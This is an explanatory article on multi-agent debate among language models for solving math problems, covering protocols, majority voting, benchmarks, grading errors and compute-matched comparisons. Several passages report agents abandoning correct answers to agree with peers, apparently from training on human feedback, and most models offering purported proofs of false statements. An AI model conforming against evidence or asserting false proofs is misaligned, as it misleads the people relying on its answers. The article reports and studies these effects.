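# How Language Models Critique, Revise and Persuade One Another When Solving Math Problems

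## What happens when language models debate a math problem?

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting an answer from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model solve the same problem separately, read one another's solutions, and revise their own before the system settles on one answer. Each copy, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, is called an agent. The protocol is the set of rules that determines who speaks, who sees what, when an answer may change, and how the final answer is chosen.

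Research on debate between language models has grown quickly since 2023. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies, 14 of them from 2023 and 70 from 2025. They also found no agreed definition of debate. Some researchers require the agents to end on a common answer, some do not, and some want a judge in charge. Researchers often test debate on mathematics because a program can compare a numerical answer with the known one.

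### Why two attempts differ, and what a vote does with them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same question produces nearly the same text every time. Under sampling, it picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6 percent, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67 and 33 percent. Each token depends on those before it, so one early pick can change the whole solution.

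Suppose a language model is asked for the original price of a coat that costs 96 euros after a shop raised the price by 20 percent and later cut the new price by 20 percent. In one attempt, the model may call the original price x, write the raised price as 1.2x and the final price as 0.8 × 1.2x = 0.96x, and get 100 euros. In another attempt, the same model may start by saying that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut cancel out, and get 96 euros.

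Both attempts are chains of thought, which are solutions that show the intermediate steps before the answer. Models do better on multi-step problems when they work this way. In a debate, the written steps also let another agent check the reasoning, which it couldn't do if it saw only the answer "96".

The simplest way to combine several attempts at a problem is to take the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) did this with 40 independently sampled solutions per problem, ignoring the reasoning in each. The method is called self-consistency or majority vote, although the winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 percent for one greedy solution to 74.4 percent.

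A majority vote can be more accurate than a single attempt. If each of three attempts is independently right with probability p, at least two are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.648 when p = 0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, provided the wrong answers are spread out. For example, if 30 percent of attempts reach the right answer and the rest are split evenly among seven wrong ones, 40 attempts would give the right answer 12 votes on average and each wrong answer 4.

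Voting tends to fail when one mistake is more common than the correct answer. If 45 percent of attempts at the coat problem wrongly cancel the percentages and get 96, while only 30 percent get the correct answer of 100, the vote will tend to return 96, and adding more attempts will make that more certain. A vote also cannot return an answer that no attempt produced. Debate could in principle overcome both limits, because the agents read the work behind the answers.

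### One debate from start to finish

Three agents, A, B and C, start by answering the coat problem separately. All three are copies of one model, as in 81.5 percent of the debate set-ups that Motger and colleagues catalogued. A gets 100, while B and C get 96. A majority vote at this point would return 96.

Next, the program that runs the debate copies the solutions of B and C into A's prompt, and does the same for the other two agents. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the problem, the context and the tokens before it. The model's parameters stay frozen and only the context grows, so debate affects an agent's response only by changing what the agent reads before it writes.

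Designers of a debate have to decide what each agent reads and when. In 72.2 percent of the set-ups in the review, every agent can see every other, and 86.1 percent pass messages on word for word, with summaries a distant second. In a simultaneous debate, all agents write at once after reading the previous round; in a sequential one, they take turns. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared the two using moral dilemmas rather than mathematics. In its sequential version, each model sees the verdicts of all the models that went before it in the same round. If the coat agents had taken turns, with B and C first, A would have read two solutions ending in 96 before writing its own.

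A critique is a message that says what is wrong with a given solution, ideally naming the faulty step. Here it is easy to write a good one, which would say that B took the 20 percent cut from the original price, whereas the shop took it from the raised price. A starting price of 96 would rise to 115.20 and then drop to 92.16, which contradicts the problem. In many protocols, though, no agent sends such a message. Each agent reads the other solutions and does any checking while working out its next answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this private critique in *Learning from Self-Debate*.

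Other protocols have a separate stage for criticism. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents solve logic puzzles by working out each player's role from the players' statements. The agents take turns arguing about one player. Each agent then reviews the discussion and decides whether to change the role it assigned to that player before they all move on to the next.

After reading, each agent revises by writing a new solution. It may keep its answer, repair it, reach a new one, or take over an answer that another agent gave, which is called peer adoption. Peer adoption is beneficial when it corrects a wrong answer and harmful when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Both outcomes are possible in the coat problem.

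When the debate goes well, B works through A's equation, tests its own answer, and gets 92.16 instead of the 96 given in the problem, so it switches to 100. C does the same, and A keeps its answer. If only one of them had switched, 100 would still have won the vote two to one.

In the bad outcome, A reads two solutions that agree with each other and disagree with its own. In its next solution, A accepts the other agents' claim that equal percentages cancel and answers 96. B and C have each read one solution that disagrees with theirs and one that agrees, and they keep their answers.

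| | First answers | A convinces the others | A gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Agent B | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| Agent C | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| Majority vote | 96 | 100 | 96 |

When A gives in, the system returns the same wrong answer as a vote without any debate. But the debate also removes the only correct solution from the final round, so a judge who reads only that round can no longer pick it. All three agents agree at the end whether A gives in or persuades the other two, so their agreement doesn't show which of these happened.

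A protocol also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Another lets the agents continue until they all agree, up to a cap, which the study of moral dilemmas set at four rounds. *ARLArena* (2026) describes a rule under which debate begins only if no answer already has the support of more than half the agents. This saves effort on easy problems, but it would have prevented the coat debate. B and C form a majority from the start, so the system would return 96 without B or C reading A's solution.

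The last step is to choose the final answer. Majority vote is the most common method. Motger and colleagues found that, among set-ups that specify a decision mechanism, 46.4 percent use majority vote and 20.6 percent require unanimity. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a different kind of vote, in which each agent votes for an agent, possibly itself, and the agent with the most votes supplies the answer. Alternatively, a judge, either a model or a person, decides by comparing the solutions without access to the reference answer.

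### The 2023 experiments

In May 2023, Du, Li and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain gave the method its standard form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had copies of a ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, answer separately and then revise after reading one another's answers. Most runs used three agents and two rounds, but papers count rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the separate first answers as round one, so two rounds contain a single revision. Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments used five agents on competition problems, count the first answers as round zero and call the same sequence one round of debate.

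The short revision prompt for word problems contained the other agents' solutions, an instruction to use them as additional information in answering, the problem again, and a request for a single number in a box. It had no instruction to look for errors. Agents agreed sooner when told to update their answers "based off" the others' opinions than when given those opinions as "additional advice," but the slower debates produced better answers. After three rounds on GSM8K, agreement was 96.1 percent with the first wording and 92.3 percent with the second.

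Two of the six tasks were mathematical: evaluating arithmetic expressions of the form 12+15\*21+0-3\*27, and solving GSM8K problems. The others were choosing a chess move, naming a legal chess move, writing short biographies of computer scientists, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. The figures below are for the two mathematical tasks and come from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), the version of the paper that a machine-learning conference published a year later under the same title.

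| Method | Arithmetic (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One attempt, then a self-check | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

The vote in this table used six attempts per problem, to match three agents each writing twice. This makes it a compute-matched baseline, meaning a simpler method with the same budget of model calls or tokens as the protocol under test. The 2023 version reported only 69.0 percent for the arithmetic vote, so debate's lead over voting shrank from about 13 points to about 7 between the two versions.

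Each task had only 100 problems, and debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K is about as large as the reported uncertainty in each score (±3.9 points for the vote and ±3.5 for debate). Debate also led by 5 and 8 points on two further sets of GSM8K problems, so its advantage looks fairly consistent, though the size is uncertain. With GPT-4, a stronger model, the gap was larger on MATH, a set of competition problems. Debate scored 56 percent and the vote 45, again with wide margins. These results all come from models that are now old, and the main one got a third of its six-number sums wrong on a single try.

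In a side experiment, Du and colleagues compared debates in which agents saw each other's full solutions with debates in which they saw only final answers. Without the reasoning, GSM8K accuracy fell from 85.0 to 81.6 percent, about the same as with voting, and arithmetic accuracy fell from 81.8 to 77.5 percent. On these small samples, debate lost most of its advantage over voting when agents could no longer read each other's steps.

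In some transcripts, every agent starts with a wrong answer and the debate still reaches the correct one, which a vote on the initial answers could not do. Two agents evaluated 10+20\*23+3-11\*18 as 269 and 369, and after the exchange both gave the correct 275. In another transcript, the agents counted the laundry of an 80-room hotel. Each room has one comforter, two sheets, four pillow cases and eight towels, but the problem gives the last two numbers only indirectly, each as double the one before. One agent correctly found 15 items per room and 1,200 in all. The other first counted 9 per room, then redid the list and also reached 1,200.

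In other debates, an agent gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In one problem, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20 percent. One agent divided by 1.2 and got the right answer, 40. The other took 20 percent off 48 and rounded to 38. In the next round, the first agent called 38 incorrect, but in the same message it multiplied 48 by 0.8 and got 38 itself. In a problem about a toy factory, neither agent had the answer at first. One reached the correct 18 toys per hour in the second round, but by the third both had settled on 3.6.

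Hand-picked cases like these don't show how often each thing happens. But Du and colleagues also noticed the pattern, describing their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspecting that training on human feedback had made them so. A later check is consistent with that suspicion. On GSM8K, a small Llama model with such training reached 62.7 percent agreement after debate, compared with 51.3 percent for its counterpart without it. Du and colleagues also warned, in the 2023 version of their paper, that debates could converge on a wrong answer that the agents then confidently affirmed.

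They concluded that debate significantly improves mathematical reasoning. Later work, covered in the following sections, revises that conclusion. For example, *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes much of the gain to the vote at the end.

### Three families of protocol

The protocol of Du and colleagues is one of several in which the agents are equal peers. Each agent produces a solution, and the group decides. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more elaborate protocol of this kind on 4,181 competition problems. Three peers discuss a problem, and a poll of their confidence determines who speaks next. Once there is a candidate solution, each peer may approve, reject or revise it. The system submits a solution only when all three approve.

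In a second family, the agents have fixed roles. Yang and colleagues also built one of these for the same problems. A planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes the candidate solution, and a reviewer either passes it for submission or sends it back with advice. This division of labour is attractive because an agent whose only task is to find mistakes may find more of them. The drawback is that the executor can acknowledge a correct warning without changing its solution, whereas a peer with a veto can hold up the submission.

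Whether this kind of pipeline counts as debate depends on the definition. Motger and colleagues exclude one-way feedback without discussion, and only 6.0 percent of the designs they include have an agent assigned to verify statements or intermediate results.

The remaining family, which is older than the other work described here, puts a proposer and a critic before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out as a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. They designed the game to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided, and it rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

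If an agent defended 96 in the coat problem, its opponent would have a strong incentive to show the judge one line, 0.8 × 115.20 = 92.16, which the judge can check without solving the problem. Researchers have tested whether this helps a weaker judge separately from whether debate solves more problems.

Many designs mix the families. In 2023, at about the same time as Du's group, Liang and colleagues proposed a design in which one model gives an answer, a second argues for an opposing one, and a moderator runs the exchange until the two converge. When Du and colleagues tried it on their arithmetic task, it scored 51.5 percent, well below the 67.0 percent of a single attempt without debate. Du's group was testing a competitor to its own method, but the result is an early sign that debate can also make answers worse.

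## How are debate protocols tested on hard mathematics?

Newer models rarely fail on the arithmetic and word problems used in the 2023 experiments, so researchers have added benchmarks (sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule) that cover competition problems and, more recently, research mathematics.

### Final answers and full proofs

In most of these benchmarks, each problem has one final answer, such as a number or a formula. A program or a model compares the debaters' answer with the benchmark's reference answer. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MATH has 5,000 (*Omni-MATH*, 2024). The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, is harder than either. It has two papers of 15 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Omni-MATH is a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Most debate researchers who use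 it would now want the cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2, which has 4,181 problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. OlymMATH and IMO-AnswerBench also contain olympiad-level problems with short answers.

Old contest problems are on the internet, often with solutions, so a model may have read them during training. To avoid this, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new contests within hours or days of their taking place. It also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty, and found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 papers. New contests can still contain familiar problems, since versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 were already online. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need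 another agent's argument, so leaked problems probably make protocols look more alike than they are.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that go beyond contest mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, a research institute, which keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

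A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning, by guessing a pattern or trying every case, so other benchmarks require a full proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the current version of MathArena, which includes the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Human experts reviewed the scores on these problems. MathArena also includes ArXivLean, a set of 41 statements from recent research papers. Models must prove these statements in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

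Another set, BrokenArXiv, contains 87 false statements made by altering real results. A model passes if it says the statement is false or admits it can't prove the statement. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time and the next-best model 38 percent. Most models usually gave a purported proof of the false statement.

### How much room the benchmarks leave

A protocol can raise accuracy only on problems that a single attempt gets wrong. If a model already solves 97 percent of a benchmark alone, even a perfect protocol can add only 3 points. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) reports dropping GSM8K because both models scored so high that no method could gain more than a point or two. The same effect appears within Omni-MATH-2, where Yang and colleagues found that collaboration added at most about 2 points on the two easiest of ten difficulty tiers, but roughly 10 to 20 points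 on tiers 6 to 9.

Problems can also be too hard. If no agent gets close to a solution, the agents have little to adopt or repair in one another's work, and every protocol scores near zero.

The right benchmark depends on the model being tested. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The model solved 23 percent of the problems in a single attempt, which left plenty of room for improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that such contests no longer separate the leading models but remain useful for small models and for testing new methods.

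FrontierMath scores approached 100 percent within a year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By autumn, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 97.6 percent for the new model on a corrected version of the tier. That corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 problems Epoch keeps private.

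| Benchmark | Problems | What gets graded | A leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Final answer | Near the ceiling |
| MATH | 5,000 | Final answer | Near the ceiling |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | Final answer | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| HMMT February 2026 | 33 | Final answer | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| Omni-MATH-2, cleaned | 4,181 | Final answer | 90% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 295 | Final answer | 87% (Claude Fable 5) |
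| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | Final answer | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| USAMO 2026 | 6 | Full proof | 98% (GPT-5.5) |
| ArXivLean | 41 | Proof in Lean | 17% (GPT-5.5) |

The Omni-MATH-2 score dates from January and the ArXivLean score from May, so newer models would probably do better on both. Scores on research questions with a final answer are also approaching the maximum. GPT-5.5 solved 74 percent of MathArena's set in May, and LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, lists Claude Opus 5 at about 91 percent on the June set.

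The remaining option is to test on unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of these, launched in July, in which a program checks each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it. Debate experiments with the strongest models may have to use such problems. Experiments with small open models can still use AIME, but their results may not carry over to a model that rarely makes the mistakes debate is supposed to correct.

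### How grading works, and where it fails

AIME answers are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two whole numbers. Other answers can be written correctly in many forms, so Balunovic and colleagues wrote a program that turns a model's answer into an algebraic expression and tests whether it equals the reference. A language model checks the same answer separately, and a person reviews any case where the program and the language model disagree.

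When a test has thousands of problems, researchers usually give a language model each problem, its solution and the reference answer, and ask whether the solution matches the reference. Having the reference makes this task easier than a debate judge's, but the grader still makes mistakes.

Ballon and colleagues found flaws in both the questions and the graders. A mathematician read all 4,428 Omni-MATH problems, and the team edited 647 of them. It set aside another 247 that a grader could not score fairly because they depended on a picture, called for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise defective. For 28 of the 61 problems with pictures, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, but the grader, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 replies wrong.

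The team then had five models solve the remaining 4,181 problems and graded every answer twice, once with GPT-5 mini and once with Omni-Judge, a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained to grade answers. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini graded, with 89.9 percent. When Omni-Judge graded, it scored 83.4 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first.

Two mathematicians checked which grader was right on 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers where the graders disagreed. When neither the problem nor its reference answer was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 percent of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. For example, it rejected GPT-5's answer of (3 + √93)/6 for the height of a cone, although this equals the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6.

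Some equivalences are much harder to see. In another problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, while GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4, both give 7. The two mathematicians used several language models to help prove that the formulas always agree. GPT-5 mini had accepted GPT-5's answer, but Omni-Judge had not.

Reference answers can also be wrong or incomplete, as they were in 11 of the 100 disagreements. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because faulty references tend to cause disagreements. One problem called for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since mn − 1 = 17 divides m² + n² = 85, and GPT-5 had correctly found infinitely many pairs. GPT-5 mini followed its instruction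 to trust the reference and marked the answer wrong. With a reference like this, a debate loses credit if a correct agent persuades the others.

Similar total scores can hide many grading errors. GPT-5 scored 84.5 percent when graded by GPT-5 mini and 83.5 percent when graded by Omni-Judge, but the two graders disagreed on about 8 percent of its answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

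The graders' scores also tended to differ more on harder problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12 points on the hardest. Protocols also have the most room to differ on hard problems, so a weak grader can hide a real gain there, or could create a false one if, for example, one protocol tends to produce simpler-looking answers. Yang and colleagues used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, as both solver and grader, then regraded all the answers with two other models. Any two of the three graders disagreed on between 3.4 and 5.8 percent of answers.

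Benchmark problems can contain errors even after expert review. Epoch AI once estimated, from a second review of a sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correcting. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. On June 12, Epoch AI released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, so scores from before and after that date are not comparable.

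A proof checker such as Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but the problem still has to be stated correctly in the checker's language. Epoch AI has built a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, stated in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch warns that they may contain errors.

### What researchers measure

The basic measure is first-submission accuracy, the share of problems where the protocol's first submitted answer is correct. The agents may have discussed and revised that answer many times before submitting it. Researchers may also report agent accuracy, the share of individual agents' answers that are correct. Bao and colleagues tested ordinary debate on AIME with four agents and five rounds, and measured 29.8 percent agent accuracy and 29.6 percent accuracy for the majority vote. Comparing a debate's majority vote with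 one agent's first answer would mix the effect of discussion with the effect of voting.

Accuracy alone also hides what happened during the debate. Each answer can go through one of four transitions:

| Before the exchange | After the exchange | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | None |
| Wrong | Right | Gain |
| Right | Wrong | Loss |
| Wrong | Wrong | None |

The change in accuracy is the share of answers that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. A gain of 4 points on 100 problems could mean 4 corrections and no new errors, or 20 corrections and 16 new errors. In the second case, a better rule for when a model should change its answer could raise accuracy much further.

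The net change in accuracy also depends on the starting accuracy. If agents are right 80 percent of the time and give up 5 percent of their right answers, they lose 4 percentage points. Only 20 percent of their answers are wrong, so they must correct a fifth of those to break even. Researchers can count these transitions for single agents or for the group's final answer, and the counts can differ. For example, when A gave in on the coat problem, A's answer changed but the majority answer didn't.

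Some protocols let agents try again after a grader tells them that their answer is wrong. The success rate of these protocols needs to be measured separately, because the grader knows the answer and the agents don't. Suppose that each independent attempt has a 40 percent chance of being right. A majority vote among three attempts, which requires at least two to be right, succeeds 35 percent of the time. If the system can instead submit up to three attempts one at a time and stop when the grader accepts one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. The success rate rises without any improvement in reasoning, because the grader picks out the right answer and keeps the system from abandoning it.

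The effect is just as large in practice. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a lone agent solved 57.4 percent of problems on its first submission and 78.8 percent after retries with feedback. A fair test of debate must therefore either exclude feedback or give the single agent the same chance to retry, as this one did. They also counted how often each protocol called the grader, which was 1.69 times per problem for the lone agent. Outside a benchmark, there is no reference answer to check against, but a proof checker can still reject a bad formal proof without one.

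Researchers usually measure a protocol's computation in tokens per problem. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) report both token use and accuracy for every protocol they compare. The number of agents or rounds is a poor substitute because one agent may write a few lines and another many pages. In Yang and colleagues' study, peer discussions averaged about 616,000 tokens per problem, compared with 18,000 for a single attempt.

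### How large a gain has to be

A benchmark contains only a sample of the problems it could have included, so any score depends partly on luck. If a system would solve a fraction p of all such problems and researchers test it on n of them, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The measured score will usually fall within two standard errors of p.

A score of 80 percent on one year's 30 AIME problems has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points, so it is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 65 to 95 percent. A score of 85 percent on the 4,181 problems of Omni-MATH-2 has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/4181) = 0.0055, or about half a point.

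Many researchers run each problem several times. Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers per problem and treat them as independent trials, which halves the standard error. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model does on those problems. But four attempts at one problem give less evidence about other problems than single attempts at four different ones, so the calculation can make a result look more general than it is.

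Comparing two protocols on the same problems helps, because problems that both solve or both miss cancel out. Suppose that, on 30 problems, debate solves two that voting misses and voting solves one that debate misses. Debate leads by one problem, or 3.3 points, but the standard error is still 5.7 points. If instead there are 4,181 problems, and debate solves 272 that voting misses while voting solves 147 that debate misses, debate's lead is slightly smaller, at 3 points, but the standard error is only about 0.5 points.

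A published gain of two or three points on one year's AIME is less than one problem, and is no evidence that a protocol is better. A 3-point gain would equal two standard errors on a test of about 440 problems, assuming that the protocols' results differ on a tenth of them. If researchers tested the protocols on separate sets, at around 80 percent accuracy, each set would need about 1,400 problems.

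Somewhat larger gains can be uncertain too. Bao and colleagues added a step to debate in which each agent writes advice to each of the others before they revise. On the three years of AIME, this raised the accuracy of the vote from 29.6 to 34.8 percent, a gain of between four and five problems out of 90. They repeated the experiment three times and reported that the scores varied by about 2 points. That figure covers only the variation from rerunning the models on the same 90 problems. The choice of problems is a further source of uncertainty, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points. The improvement may well be real, but the AIME results alone are not enough to establish it.

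On benchmarks with thousands of problems, grading is a bigger concern than sampling error. Changing the grader shifted Gemini 3 Pro's score on Omni-MATH-2 by 6.5 points, more than ten times the score's standard error. Adding problems would not shrink that gap, so a 3-point gain on such a benchmark is convincing only if it also appears with a second, stronger grader.

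## Does debate solve more problems than independent attempts at the same cost?

Debate usually beats a single attempt at a problem, but it takes several times as much computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged the results from *Debate or Vote* across 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Single attempts averaged 67.0 percent, and debates among five agents averaged 71.5 percent. A majority vote over the same five agents' first answers, given before any of them had read another's work, averaged 74.7 percent.

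A debate produces several solutions, uses more tokens for reasoning, and lets agents read one another's work. Only the last is unique to debate. The other two can raise accuracy without it, so a fair baseline should include them. The usual baseline is a majority vote over independent attempts that together use as many tokens as the debate. Another is a single agent that uses the same number of tokens on a longer chain of thought.

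### How many attempts a debate would buy

Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, counting the first answers as round one. If the problem takes c tokens to state and a solution takes ℓ tokens, one independent attempt costs c + ℓ. The debate makes KT calls of this kind. In every round after the first, each agent also reads the K − 1 solutions of the others. Dividing the total by the cost of one attempt gives Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for the number of attempts the debate would buy:

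k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1) × ℓ/(c + ℓ)

If a problem is 100 tokens long and each solution is 400, one independent attempt uses 500 tokens. In a debate with three agents and two rounds, the agents write six solutions and read six from one another, which takes as many tokens as 6 + 6 × 0.8 = 10.8 attempts. Du and colleagues gave the vote only six attempts, which matches the debate's number of calls but not its tokens. The reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and a debate with five agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as 47 attempts. In practice, the peer discussions of Yang and colleagues used as many tokens as 34 single attempts.

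Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. For the same money as Du's protocol, a vote could therefore use between six and eleven independent attempts.

Debate and voting don't always have to use the same number of tokens for a comparison to be informative. If a vote with fewer tokens ties with or beats a debate, the debate's extra tokens gave it no advantage. If the debate wins, the result shows a gain over voting at equal token use only when the vote had at least as many tokens. Most studies match the number of model calls instead, which favours debate, so their null results are more informative than their positive ones.

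### Plain debate against a vote

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran the first broad test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They tested five published debate methods, including Du's, giving each about six model calls per problem. The tests used four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1) and nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. No debate method was significantly better than a single chain of thought in more than 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Majority voting had the highest score in most cases where it could be used.

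Mathematics was the most favourable area for debate. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a single chain of thought scored 72.9 percent and a vote among independent attempts scored 74.0. Du's protocol scored 75.4, and Exchange-of-Thought, which adds roles and confidence ratings, scored 75.9. The other three methods scored between 51.9 and 69.4, so they fell further below the single chain of thought than the best two rose above it. On GSM8K, the vote led with 95.7 percent, against 94.9 for Du's protocol. Debate's lead of one or two points over the vote on MATH may disappear if the vote uses the same number of tokens.

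Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the largest matched comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, testing 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models because these still get many benchmark questions wrong. On benchmarks of 100 questions each, they compared a three-round debate between three copies of a model, which takes nine generations, with a vote over nine independent attempts by the same model.

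| Task | One attempt (%) | Debate (%) | Vote of nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple choice) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate beat a single attempt by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where most models were already at or near 100 percent. It had no significant advantage over a vote among nine independent attempts on any task, and it did significantly worse on CommonsenseQA. The debates also took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Almost all of the extra tokens came from agents reading one another's solutions. With the same number of tokens, the vote could have included about 30 attempts.

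Three Qwen3.5 models departed from the average, scoring 4 to 7 points higher on GSM8K with debate than with the vote. But all three also scored lower with the vote than with a single attempt, which is odd for models that are right more than 90 percent of the time and may be due to a fault in those runs. The mathematics in this study is also easy, so the results are weak evidence about competition problems, where agents may have more to learn from one another's work.

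The study also shows how such comparisons can go wrong. A debate's transcript grows every round, and for five models that write very long solutions, it exceeded the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In Ferreira and colleagues' closest comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this, and the gap was 0.06 points afterwards.

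A second fault had the opposite effect, favoring debate, and either fault alone was large enough to produce a publishable result. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points. The software had cut off some models' reasoning after 4,096 tokens, which hurt independent attempts more because debating agents could finish early by building on their peers' answers. With the full token allowance, debate scored 54.3 percent and the vote among independent attempts scored 54.9 percent.

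### Messages about the wrong question

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds. The debates used an average of 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 independent attempts. They reached 56.7 percent accuracy, while a vote over 16 independent attempts reached 58.1 percent with fewer tokens. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval from 6.5 points below the vote to 3.5 points above it. The interval rules out a large benefit from debate for this model on these questions, but not a small one.

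In a placebo version, the program replaced every peer message with one written about a different question. Accuracy fell only to 55.0 percent, so most of what the debate achieved didn't depend on agents reading relevant arguments. It could have come from having several first answers and more chances to reconsider. All five agents also gave the same wrong answer more often after debate, on 16.4 percent of questions compared with 2.4 percent for five independent attempts.

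The experiment was less informative about longer thinking, because the prompt meant to make a single agent think for longer produced slightly shorter answers than the ordinary one. Better evidence comes from a study by Tran and Kiela, one of nine whose results Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined. They gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens. Across 96 comparisons, the multi-agent systems were 0.7 points behind on average, though they were ahead in a third of the comparisons. That is close to a tie, so exchange between agents seems to do about as well as one agent thinking for longer.

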